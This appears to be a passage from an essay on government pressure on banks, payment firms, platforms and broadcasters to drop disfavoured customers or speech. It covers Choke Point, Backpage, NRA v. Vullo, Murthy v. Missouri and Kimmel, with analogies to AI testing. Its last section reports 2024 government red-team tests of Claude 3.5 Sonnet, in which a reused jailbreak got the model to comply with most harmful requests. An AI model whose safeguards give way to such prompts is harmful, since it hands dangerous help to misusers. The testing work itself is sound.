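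The inspector general reached a narrower conclusion, that the FDIC had played an "inconsequential" part in the operation. The auditors found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. At the 23 banks they examined, executives reported no pressure to drop sellers of guns, ammunition or tobacco, but they did report pressure over payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans against a borrower's next wage. The banks were not a random sample, so the findings can't rule out pressure elsewhere.

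FDIC officials had opposed payday lending by banks for years. In February 2006 they wrote to the 11 banks they supervised that still offered payday loans, and by August all 11 had stopped. Two of the letters questioned whether any bank should be in the business, although the agency's written policy allowed it. In 2011 an official explained to colleagues that, apparently "because of legal considerations", the FDIC had never publicly told banks they couldn't do business with payday lenders.

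The auditors reconstructed one case in detail. In October 2012 an examiner in the Chicago region noticed an unusual number of returned payments at a bank that processed transactions for a payday lender. Because of this, the regional director withdrew a recommendation for a seat on an FDIC advisory committee before anyone had visited the bank. Examiners visited in December and found reasonable fraud controls, though they recommended improvements. The regional office still decided to get the bank to end its relationship with the lender.

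On a call in February 2013, an FDIC supervisor told the bank's chief executive that its relationship with the lender carried risks that might not be acceptable. The main concern was the bank's reputation, because the lender had an "F" from the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that grades companies. Right after the call, the supervisor wrote to a colleague that the grade was the strongest argument available, because the bank was legally entitled to keep the customer and was managing the relationship reasonably. A week later, the FDIC's regional office wrote to the bank's board that the agency generally found activities related to payday lending "unacceptable for an insured depository institution."

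The bank gave in that June. Its chief executive pointed out that nobody had cited it for breaking any rule and that a consultant had found no significant risk. State regulators did not object to the relationship either. The next day the supervisor wrote that the FDIC was succeeding through "moral persuasion" and that legally "we don't have much of a position, if any."

The regional director told the auditors that he had acted on his impression that senior officials in Washington disliked such services. He recalled a former senior official telling regional directors to demand exit plans from banks, but that official denied it. The head of consumer protection in Washington knew about the strategy. Nobody told the regional director that his office's letter conflicted with policy until Choke Point reached the news. The inspector general concluded that the senior officials under review had no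 personal or political agenda and had acted on a "widely-held understanding" of what the agency's leaders disfavoured. Staff at an AI testing centre could likewise press a developer because of what they guess their superiors think of a model's answers.

The auditors could reconstruct these events because officials had explained their reasoning in emails. They could not determine how often this happened because the FDIC did not centrally track its letters about payment processing. The agency later required staff to document and report any recommendation that a bank close a deposit account, and stopped accepting reputation as the only reason. It also contacted the Chicago-area bank to clarify its policy, but the bank still stopped processing the lender's payments. The Justice Department ended the operation in August 2017, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Justice Department Ends Operation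 Choke Point* (2017).

### Whether the targeted businesses lost credit

Pressure on a bank harms its customers only if they can't go elsewhere. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2023) tested this with confidential Federal Reserve records of corporate loans above $1 million at banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Justice Department had targeted only some of these banks, and at different times, so the researchers could compare how targeted and untargeted banks treated firms in the listed industries.

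Targeted banks cut the credit they had committed to small and medium-sized firms in those industries by 10 percent, and ended more lending relationships. They did not cut credit to large firms. Most of the affected firms replaced the money at other banks on similar terms, and their profits and investment did not change measurably. But smaller firms with heavy debts lost a modest amount of credit overall.

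Billy Xu, one of the researchers, told the University of Rochester that the operation failed because it targeted only some banks. The study cannot show what would have happened if officials had pressed all banks at once. It also leaves out small loans and payment processing, which mattered most to many of the merchants who complained. Sachdeva and colleagues describe the FDIC as the Justice Department's partner in the operation, a larger role than the inspector general found.

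People who dislike one AI model's answers can switch to another, as these firms switched banks, unless officials have pressed every leading developer. Pressing them all would be much easier than pressing every bank, because there are only a handful of leading developers.

### The crypto letters and reputation risk

The FDIC kept asking banks to hold back from activities that worried it. Between March 2022 and May 2023, it wrote to some banks that offered or planned cryptocurrency services, asking them to pause or not to expand while it gathered information. Like Maryland's film censors, the agency had no deadline for replying. Its inspector general reported this in October 2023 and also found that the agency had not told banks what would end the review.

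The letters became public through a lawsuit. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, hired a research firm to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the firm sued in 2024 when the FDIC withheld them. The agency released about two dozen letters that December with heavy redactions, and fuller versions in January 2025 after a judge objected. In February its new acting chairman, Travis Hill, published 175 more documents. He said that banks had almost always met resistance, sometimes including months without a reply, and that most had stopped trying.

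Hill had criticised the policy before he took charge, and his predecessors had reasons for caution. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Silvergate, a bank that specialised in crypto companies, lost about two-thirds of those customers' deposits in the last three months of that year. The documents prove that officials asked banks to stop and then kept them waiting, but not whether officials mainly wanted to protect the banks or to keep the crypto industry out of banking. Many of them probably wanted both.

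Both episodes increased opposition to the idea of reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity, whether accurate or not, will cost a bank money or customers. In March 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining banks for it. The Federal Reserve did the same in June. In October the Comptroller's office and the FDIC proposed a binding rule that would forbid examiners from criticising a bank over reputation risk, or from pushing it to drop customers because of their political or religious views or their lawful but unpopular business.

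Supporters of the change argue that examiners have no reliable way to measure reputation, so they can use the term to present their own dislikes as findings. The payday case supports this argument, since the supervisor's best evidence was a grade from a private organisation. If bad publicity threatens a bank, the effects should show up in deposits, lawsuits or funding costs, which examiners already watch.

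Opponents reply that the warning may then come too late. Banks depend on confidence, and customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023. An examiner who sees a scandal coming should be able to mention it. Removing the term may also achieve less than supporters hope. In the payday case, the FDIC's letter cited compliance, legal and third-party risks as well as reputation, so the agency could have sent it without mentioning reputation.

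In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance, and to find and penalise banks that had dropped customers for political reasons. Banks that used to worry about the risk of serving controversial customers may now feel pressure to keep them.

### Backpage v. Dart

The disputes over payday loans and cryptocurrency raised few questions about free speech because they concerned businesses rather than opinions. Such questions do arise when an official asks a financial company to cut off a publisher. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to stop the sex-related advertisements on Backpage, a classified advertising website that he blamed for the growth of sex trafficking. He had no authority over Visa or Mastercard, which handled payments for the advertisements, but he wrote to both as sheriff and asked them to "immediately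 cease and desist."

Dart reminded the companies of their duty to report suspicious transactions and cited the federal law on money laundering. He also asked each to name a contact person within a week. Volokh quotes an earlier strategy memo by a member of Dart's staff, which suggested "reminders" of the companies' "own potential liability". Dart's staff then telephoned to say that the sheriff was about to hold a press conference and that its tone would depend on whether the companies had dropped Backpage. Employees at one company thought this looked like blackmail. Both companies stopped serving the site.

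The Seventh Circuit appeals court ruled that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment. Executives at the card companies denied that he had coerced them, and the court thought a prosecution unlikely. But it held that an official may not use such threats to suppress speech, even if they are empty or the recipient ignores them. The memo supported the ruling because it showed what the sheriff's office had hoped the letter would do.

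Lakier thinks the court relied on the weaker of Dart's two threats, a remote chance of prosecution, when the companies had more to fear from the press conference. Judges hesitate to treat criticism as coercion because officials must be free to criticise. She answers that Dart could have held his press conference and denounced the companies as harshly as he liked, but that he should not have offered to soften his criticism in return for their compliance, which also spared him from defending his accusations in public.

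Dart's concern about Backpage was well founded. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution. But the authorities acted through criminal proceedings, in which the defendants could contest the evidence.

### NRA v. Vullo

Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had much more power over the companies she addressed. She could investigate banks and insurers, impose penalties through settlements and refer cases for prosecution. In October 2017 the department began investigating Carry Guard, a type of insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. Carry Guard covered people who shot someone, even if they had used more than reasonable force. Within weeks investigators concluded that the insurance probably broke state law and that the NRA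 had been promoting it without a licence.

In February 2018 a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The account of what happened next comes partly from the NRA's complaint, which the courts had to treat as true at this stage of the case. The Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) summarises the allegations. Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which had underwritten some NRA policies, and told them she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA. She also discussed a range of technical violations in this part of the insurance business, and made clear that Lloyd's could avoid liability for them if it helped her campaign. Lloyd's allegedly agreed to scale back its NRA business, and in exchange she would confine enforcement to the Lloyd's syndicates that served the NRA.

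Vullo's public statements are undisputed. On April 19, 2018, she sent banks and insurers guidance letters encouraging them to review any relationship with the NRA or "similar gun promotion organizations", consider "reputational risks", and act promptly to manage those risks. The letters mentioned no investigation or penalty. In a press release the same day, Governor Andrew Cuomo quoted her urging companies to join those that had already ended their arrangements with the NRA. Lloyd's announced in May that it would stop insuring the NRA.

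Lloyd's, Lockton and Chubb settled with the department between May and December. All three paid penalties, admitted that some of the NRA programmes had broken the law, and agreed to limit their future business with the NRA. According to Lakier, the NRA also alleged that several banks had withdrawn bids for its business after the letters.

When weighing evidence like this, courts often consider how the official worded the request, what power the official had over the recipient, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled for Vullo. It found the wording of her letters even-handed and saw her dealings with Lloyd's as a normal way of resolving real violations.

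The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in May 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor treated the four questions as guideposts, none of them decisive alone, and considered the letters and the alleged meetings together. Vullo's power made the companies less likely to feel free to ignore her. Her offer of leniency did not help her case, because an official can coerce a company by promising to overlook its violations as well as by threatening to punish them. Vullo could pursue the companies' real violations to enforce insurance law, but not to suppress the NRA's advocacy.

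An AI agency would be making the kind of bargain the NRA accused Vullo of making if it offered to overlook a gap in a developer's safeguards in return for different political answers from the developer's model.

The NRA still lost the case. The justices had decided only that its complaint, if true, described a violation, and they let the lower court reconsider whether Vullo was immune. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, officials do not have to pay damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In July 2025 the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune because, although the general ban on coercion was clearly established, its application to her conduct was not. It reasoned that she had used regulation to influence other companies' sale of insurance, which is not itself expression. Backpage had involved card payments, which are no more expressive than insurance,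 but Seventh Circuit decisions do not bind courts in New York.

On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reported that no justice noted a dissent. No court had tested the account of the Lloyd's meetings, some of which the NRA knew only from a confidential source.

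A company pressed by a federal official would be in a weaker legal position than one pressed by a state official. Lakier explains that Congress has authorised damages against state officials who violate the First Amendment, but never against federal officials, such as AI testers at the Commerce Department. Companies pressed by federal officials can usually ask only for a court order against future pressure, which is little use once they have complied.

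### The intent test and the force test

Lakier argues that before Vullo, lower courts used two different tests without admitting it. Under the intent test, a court asks whether the official was trying to suppress speech through a threat or inducement that the recipient would recognise as one. This test explains why Backpage won and why the suit over the Staten Island billboards could go ahead. Some judges have also applied it to threats that failed, reasoning that people should not lose their rights because they resisted.

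Under the force test, the official must also have applied enough pressure to make refusal unrealistic. The court that excused the Pennsylvania borough's letters about billboards found that the "quantum of governmental authority" was much smaller than in Bantam Books. The borough could threaten only civil proceedings under a zoning law it had not yet drafted.

Some judges have applied an even stricter test from a 1982 Supreme Court case about nursing homes, which held the government responsible for a private decision only if it had in effect dictated the choice. In the 1990s National Public Radio cancelled commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, who was on death row for killing a police officer. He sued, alleging that members of Congress had threatened the network's funding. A federal court assumed this was true but still dismissed his case, because Congress supplied only a small part of the network's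 budget and the network could have refused.

The judges who preferred the force test feared that if a company's nervousness could turn criticism into coercion, officials would stop criticising anyone and companies would lose the freedom to respond to public opinion. That concern is serious, but both tests protect plain advocacy. In 1980 a New York City welfare official wrote to department stores asking them not to stock a board game that mocked people on public assistance. A court found this lawful because he made a sincere argument and hinted at no punishment. Volokh points out that the official had no enforcement power over the stores, and wonders how the same letter would have looked coming from a sheriff.

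Lakier contends that NRA v. Vullo adopts the intent test. The force test would have favoured Vullo, because her letters did not openly threaten anyone and the strongest pressure she allegedly applied was a promise of leniency. New York law did not forbid companies from running reputational risks, so she could not have brought a case against one for that alone. The Court still found the complaint sufficient. It also treated a company's reaction as evidence of what the official had communicated, which implies that an unsuccessful threat can be unlawful.

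The best contrary reading relies on how little the Court claimed to change. The Court said it was applying Bantam Books, and it disowned none of the lower-court cases that had used the force test. The legal scholar Derek Bambauer, whom Lakier cites as an opponent, thinks the Court resolved the case on procedural grounds and left the hard questions open. The Court also considered how a "reasonable person" would have understood the official, and treated the official's power as relevant. That test depends more on the listener's understanding than on the official's motives. A judge could therefore limit Vullo to regulators with direct power over the companies they address, and keep dismissing cases about weaker officials.

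The contrary reading is right that a bad motive is not enough, since the Court also required conduct that a reasonable person could understand as a threat. Lakier accepts this requirement. Her argument on the main point is stronger, because it is hard to see how a court could require irresistible pressure after Vullo. The official's power is still evidence of how a reasonable company would have understood the official's words.

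### One remark by an examiner

Suppose a bank examiner notices an account that belongs to a gun-rights group. She remarks to a manager at the bank that having the group as a customer could hurt the bank's reputation. She gives no instruction and never mentions it again, and the bank closes the account a month later.

The group would almost certainly lose under the force test. The examiner named no penalty and did not follow up, so she applied less pressure than the Pennsylvania borough did with its two letters. Her power over the bank's rating is greater than any power the borough had, but a judge could reply that the bank was free to keep the customer and defend its decision. The payday lender's bank, for example, held out for four months after its first warning.

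Under the intent test, the result depends on why the examiner made the remark. If her notes show that the group's payments were bouncing unusually often, and that she raised the same concern about other customers with the same pattern, she was doing her job, even if the bank overreacted. If she had written to a colleague that she wanted the group out of the banking system and had no legal basis for it, the same remark could be unlawful. The group would still have to show that a reasonable banker would have taken the remark as a threat. Her authority supports the group's case, but her mild wording and the lack of any stated penalty weaken it. The closure proves little, because the bank may have had its own reasons.

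Under either test, a developer that heard a similar remark from an AI tester would have a weaker case than the gun group, unless it could link the tester to an agency that controlled the developer's contracts or exports.

The group would probably never get to argue about tests. It would receive a letter closing its account, and the bank could not lawfully show it the examination report. The NRA had an informant, and the emails about the payday lender came out because members of Congress had asked for an investigation. A customer without such help would have no evidence that the examiner had said anything.

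## Pressure on social media platforms, 2020 to 2026

Two states and five social media users sued the Biden administration in 2022 over restricted posts. A judge let their lawyers question officials under oath and collect the officials' emails, which gave them far better evidence than most bank customers could get. The court record ran to more than 26,000 pages. The plaintiffs still lost at the Supreme Court because they could not connect what officials had written to what had happened to particular posts.

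### White House emails and health advice

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube began removing or demoting false claims about COVID-19 in 2020, before Joe Biden became president. His White House wanted them to go further, particularly on vaccines. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes the exchanges between the White House and the platforms, and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent gives a longer, angrier account.

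In March 2021 Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, emailed Facebook about a newspaper report on the company's research into vaccine doubts, with the subject line "You are hiding the ball." His colleague Andy Slavitt added that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it." The next month Facebook demoted a Tucker Carlson video questioning a vaccine but declined to remove it because it did not qualify for removal under the company's rules. Flaherty replied that the "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection," referring to the attack on the Capitol that January.

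Some requests were milder, but they still concerned opinion. The Fifth Circuit's *Missouri v. Biden* (2023) quotes an official who did not think a platform should remove "vaccine hesitant stuff" but thought "slowing it down seems reasonable." Facebook promised the White House to remove groups and accounts that disproportionately promoted sensational material about vaccine risks, while acknowledging that users' stories of this kind were often true. An official who wants fewer people to see true stories because they discourage vaccination is favouring one side of an argument, even if lives are at stake.

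In July the White House made its complaints public. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for much more aggressive action, and Biden said the platforms were "killing people." A few days later a White House official said the administration was reviewing Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Facebook asked how it could "get back to a good place" with the White House, and in August it tightened its rules.

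The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mostly gave advice. Facebook asked the agency for reliable information about the virus in early 2020, and platforms later asked it to check specific claims. CDC staff also sent them examples of posts they considered false. One platform told the agency that it would remove several claims "as soon as the CDC debunks them." The Fifth Circuit did not find that the CDC had coerced the platforms. But by choosing to rely on its expertise, they gave a government agency the final word on some disputed scientific claims.

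### Election referrals and foreign influence

FBI agents warned platforms about covert foreign campaigns, including the activities and locations of Russian "troll farms." State Department staff explained foreign propagandists' methods, generally without reporting individual posts. These were security referrals, based on investigations that gave officials information the companies lacked. Officials objected to an account because a foreign state secretly ran it, regardless of the opinions it expressed.

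The FBI also reported domestic posts that gave the wrong polling hours or postal voting procedures. These requests weren't about opinions either, since a false polling time can stop people from voting whatever their politics. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded a wider range of posts. Until mid-2022, it passed on posts that local election officials considered disinformation, typically with a note that it would neither reward nor punish a company for its decision.

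Many claims about elections are much harder to separate from politics than a claim about polling hours. The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of research groups, collected 639 reports of misleading election content in the autumn of 2020 and shared many of them with platforms. It classed 72 percent as attempts to discredit the results with false or misleading claims. It found an element of foreign interference in fewer than 1 percent, so this collection, at least, dealt almost entirely with domestic speech.

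A real security warning can also affect political news. Shortly before the 2020 election, while Donald Trump was president, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might hack and leak documents. Some companies then banned hacked material. In October several platforms suppressed a report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter because they wrongly believed it came from such an operation. The FBI had good reason to warn companies about Russian hackers, who had leaked Democratic emails in 2016, but the warning may have helped keep a damaging story about one candidate's family from voters.

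### How often platforms complied

The Fifth Circuit wrote that the FBI's reports apparently led platforms to take posts down "50% of the time." That figure was an agent's estimate in a deposition, not a count.

Rogan O'Handley, a political commentator, alleged a much higher figure in *O'Handley v. Weber*, which the Ninth Circuit appeals court decided in 2023. He claimed that Twitter and Facebook had removed 98 percent of the posts reported by California's election cybersecurity office. The office had reported one of his tweets, which alleged election fraud, and Twitter labelled it and later suspended his account. The judges thought the alleged removal rate showed only that the companies and the state agreed about misleading election claims. As Lakier recounts, the court looked for threats strong enough to "overwhelm the private party." It found that California had only made a request that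 Twitter could refuse.

The EIP measured a much lower rate, with platforms acting on 35 percent of the links it reported. They labelled 21 percent, removed 13 percent and placed a warning in front of 1 percent. The researchers ran an automated tool on 4,832 links in December 2020 to get these figures. The tool could not tell whether a platform or the author had deleted a post, or whether a platform had shown a post to fewer people. The 35 percent figure also does not measure obedience to government, because the coalition's own members created 79 percent of the reports. Another 16 percent came from a nonprofit that mostly passed on concerns from election officials.

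None of these rates measures how many posts platforms removed because somebody reported them. People often reported posts that they thought broke a platform's own rules, so the platform might have removed some of them anyway. If a platform removes 50 of 100 reported posts but would have found and removed 40 of those unaided, the reports changed the outcome for only ten. The three sources don't include the number of reported posts that platforms would have removed unaided.

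A low rate can also mislead, because the White House pressed for stricter rules as well as individual removals, and a post that Facebook deleted under a stricter rule would not appear in any count of reported posts. The most direct evidence of such an effect concerns the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that supported the theory, which it had previously only demoted. An executive later explained internally that "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more." But Barrett noted that Facebook had announced an expansion of its COVID-19 rules in early February, before White House officials began communicating with it. The dates therefore do not fully fit the executive's explanation.

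Google and Facebook's parent company, Meta, later criticised the pressure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed his staff to take down COVID-19 posts, including satire, and that this was wrong. He added that the decisions had been Meta's own. In September 2025 lawyers for Google's parent company told the committee that officials had pressed the company over posts that broke none of its rules, but that it had continued to set its policies independently. Both companies were writing to a Republican-led committee that was investigating them, which gave them a reason to criticise Biden. They also had a reason to describe their decisions as independent, as the television executives had done over the family hour.

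The platforms refused some requests. They told White House officials several times that posts the officials had complained about broke no rules. When Slavitt wanted Facebook to remove a popular meme about vaccine harms, an executive objected that this would cross traditional boundaries of free expression. Lakier contrasts this mixed record with the almost complete compliance of booksellers in the 1950s, and suggests that the platforms' size and power may explain the difference.

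### Why the plaintiffs lost Murthy v. Missouri

In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana ordered officials at several agencies to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order but agreed that the White House and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms. After a rehearing, it also found that the CDC and CISA had "significantly encouraged" the platforms' decisions.

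The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in June 2024, a month after *NRA v. Vullo*. Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which required them to show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. The platforms had restricted the posts, but the plaintiffs had sued only the government. They also wanted an order controlling officials' future conduct, so past restrictions mattered only as evidence of what was likely to happen next. The Court did not decide whether any of the contacts were coercive, or whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test for coercion.

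Barrett required a plaintiff to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Most plaintiffs could not show this. One doctor complained about restrictions on LinkedIn, but nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn.

Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates, came closest to linking a platform's restrictions to government pressure. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But the official's suggestion was about recommending groups, not deleting them, and Facebook had replied that it no longer recommended any health groups. Facebook had also begun limiting the reach of her pages in October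 2020, before Biden was elected.

Even a clear link to a past restriction would probably not have been enough. By the time Hines sued in August 2022, the White House had largely stopped writing to platforms about COVID-19. Barrett accepted that Facebook might still be enforcing rules it had adopted under pressure, but an order against officials would not make Facebook drop them. Early pressure that succeeds can therefore leave no ongoing government conduct for a court to prohibit. Barrett observed that past injuries would have mattered much more in a suit for compensation, but compensation was not available from these federal officials.

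Alito thought Hines needed to show only that restrictions on people like her were a predictable effect of the pressure. In 2019 the Court had let states challenge a census question because they predicted it would discourage some households from responding, even though the states did not identify those households. He warned that officials would learn from the ruling that a coercive campaign may succeed if carried out "with enough sophistication." Barrett had the stronger argument about Hines's individual restrictions, since Hines herself had not drawn several of the links that Alito did. But Alito described the pressure more fully, including Facebook's anxious replies. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that the decision had made "backdoor censorship" much harder to challenge.

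The obstacle would be even greater for someone who suspected that officials had changed an AI model's answers, because a changed answer, unlike a deleted post, may have no author or date, and developers retrain models for many reasons. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* also claimed a right to hear other people whose posts the platforms had restricted. Barrett rejected this argument because it would let every user sue over anyone's censorship, and she required a concrete connection to a particular speaker. Chatbot users would probably face the same objection. The chatbot's developer could sue more easily but, like a bookseller, might have little reason to.

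### The settlements of 2026

The case went back to Louisiana, and Trump returned to office before it ended. His Justice Department settled with the states in March 2026, as MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* records. The settlement, as worded in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with "some form of punishment" to make them suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions.

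The decree lasts ten years and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official accounts of the two states, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. Agencies can still tell a platform that a post is wrong if they make no threat. The decree binds three agencies, but not the White House or the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had found that both coerced platforms.

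*Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, announced that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech." Schmitt had filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general. But the government admitted no wrongdoing, as Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* reported, and no court ruled on the merits after the Supreme Court's decision. The settlement is also weak evidence of what Biden's officials did, because the administration that signed it had long made the same accusations. In May, the Justice Department (2026) announced another settlement, with the writer Alex Berenson, and again condemned censorship "encouraged by state and federal government actors."

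### Jimmy Kimmel and the immigration trackers

Trump's officials were meanwhile putting pressure on media companies. In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks on his ABC programme about the man accused of killing Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, responded on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead." Within hours, two large owners of local stations said they would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar, one of the two owners, needed the FCC's approval for a merger.

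ABC brought Kimmel back within a week without asking a court whether Carr had made a threat. Volokh told the Senate that Carr may have violated the First Amendment. The FCC has a rule against distorting broadcast news and might have been able to impose a modest fine. But Volokh found no justification for demanding a suspension over one false statement, and no precedent in four decades for more than a token punishment. The timing suggests that Carr's words influenced ABC, although the company also faced angry viewers and the loss of many local stations.

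Each party accuses the other of censorship. A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that pressure on platforms was "one of the most egregious acts of corruption" of the Biden administration. Biden's officials had argued in court that they were only flagging posts that broke the platforms' own rules. House Democratic leaders called Carr's conduct an abuse of power and demanded his resignation, while Carr attributed the suspension to Kimmel's ratings and broadcasters' business decisions. Ted Cruz, Carr's fellow Republican and the chairman of the committee that heard Volokh, compared Carr's words to a mobster's threat.

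A clearer case involved people who tracked immigration agents. In October 2025 Facebook removed a group called ICE Sightings – Chicagoland, and Apple removed Eyes Up, an app that archived the activity of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Officials raised a security concern, arguing that such tools put agents in danger. A live map of agents' positions could help someone attack them, but an archive of past activity is much less useful for that.

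The creators of the group and the app sued. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that two former senior officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing Facebook and Apple, according to Calvert's *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* (2026). On May 5 he barred the government from demanding or pressuring the companies to suppress either tool. In June the administration was still asking a judge to dismiss claims that it had censored ICE-reporting tools (MediaPost, *Trump Admin To Judge*, 2026). The administration settled in November and agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

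These plaintiffs had to prove a much simpler chain of causation than Hines did. Their case involved one group and one app, each removed by a single company. Attorney General Pam Bondi had also announced that Facebook removed the group after hearing from her department. It would have been much harder to sue an official who had made the same request privately.

### Officials' freedom to criticise

Scholars disagree about how much of this pressure the law should stop. Daphne Keller, a platform law specialist, argued in 2023 that officials should be free to "yell at" platforms, even in harsh and foreboding language. She reasoned that voters elect politicians to advance their policies, and that it would be undemocratic if politicians lost the right to argue for those policies once they won office. On this view, Biden could say that Facebook was killing people, and the company could dispute it.

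Derek Bambauer and Will Duffield worry more about the power officials have over the companies they address. Bambauer thinks internet companies are especially vulnerable to jawboning. Duffield, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it lets officials exercise powers the law has not given them. His examples include a letter from Republican Senator John Thune pressing Facebook about its alleged exclusion of conservative topics. Pressuring a platform to carry more speech from one side can be as much an attempt to control opinion as pressuring it to remove speech. Duffield and others have proposed requiring officials to disclose such contacts.

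Keller's argument is most persuasive about public criticism, which voters can judge and companies can answer. It is weaker for private emails like Flaherty's, which became public largely through litigation. But publicity is not enough on its own, because an official who speaks publicly may also have power over the companies, as Carr did when he spoke on a public podcast while running the agency that licensed the stations.

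Volokh borrows from labour law to deal with this. Employers may argue against a trade union, but judges take into account that workers who depend on an employer may hear a threat in words that an outsider would ignore. He would treat regulated companies similarly. Officials could still make requests, but those with power over a company would have to take more care to show that their requests carried no threat. CISA's note was the kind of narrow disclaimer he doubted would help, and platforms had reason to consider what other officials said. In May 2021 the White House press secretary had called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, reminded them that Biden supported "a robust anti-trust program."

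## The first government tests of AI models, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, less than three weeks after the Louisiana judge restricted officials' contacts with social media platforms, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models before release to find out how people might misuse them. Eight more companies joined in September.

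Most of the risks on their list concerned security, such as help with biological weapons or finding software flaws, but the list also included bias and discrimination. Testers can measure some kinds of bias without taking a political side, for instance by checking whether a model rates a job application differently when only the applicant's name changes. The commitments did not distinguish this kind of bias from political slant.

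Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before release. The institute's founding plan was similarly broad, covering persuasion, biased outputs and effects on democracy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers still had not let the institute test a model before release. They do not seem to have faced any consequences for this.

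The institute's early work was narrower than its plan. UK AISI lists the subjects of its first published tests as cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, along with the effectiveness of safeguards. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools.)

### The American and British test reports

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their release. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with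 NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

The best public evidence of what the testers examined comes from two long technical reports that the American and British institutes jointly published that autumn and winter.

They first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on October 22, 2024. Each institute ran its own tests in four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the results. The model solved 32.5 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model in the American tests. It did better than the comparison models at improving other AI models. It scored well below human experts on most biology research questions, but sometimes beat them when it had software tools.

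The model's safeguards did badly. When the American testers asked directly for harmful help, the model gave them nothing useful 98 percent of the time. But US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that a jailbreak the British testers had written for the previous version of the model still worked. With it, the model complied with 78 percent of one set of harmful requests at the first attempt, and with 98 percent within five attempts.

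Any political content would most likely have appeared among these harmful requests, but none of the published categories concerned political opinion. Both institutes took requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and used the same three categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. Neither used HarmBench's misinformation category, which includes requests for false political articles. The British institute added 46 private questions about self-harm and violence, fraud, and illegal purchases and sales, and gave the model multi-step tasks involving terrorism, cybercrime and similar harms.

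Outsiders can't read the private questions, so they have to rely on the category names to know what the questions cover. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration, suggested new questions for that set and reworded old ones. The American grading prompt capped the score of any essay that hedged or gave "both sides". The grader scored only answers to harmful requests, and a high score meant that the safeguards had failed, so the cap did not penalize models for being even-handed.

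The institutes wrote that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective, and that their tests were not meant to determine what models should refuse. They tested whether the defences Anthropic had chosen to build would work.

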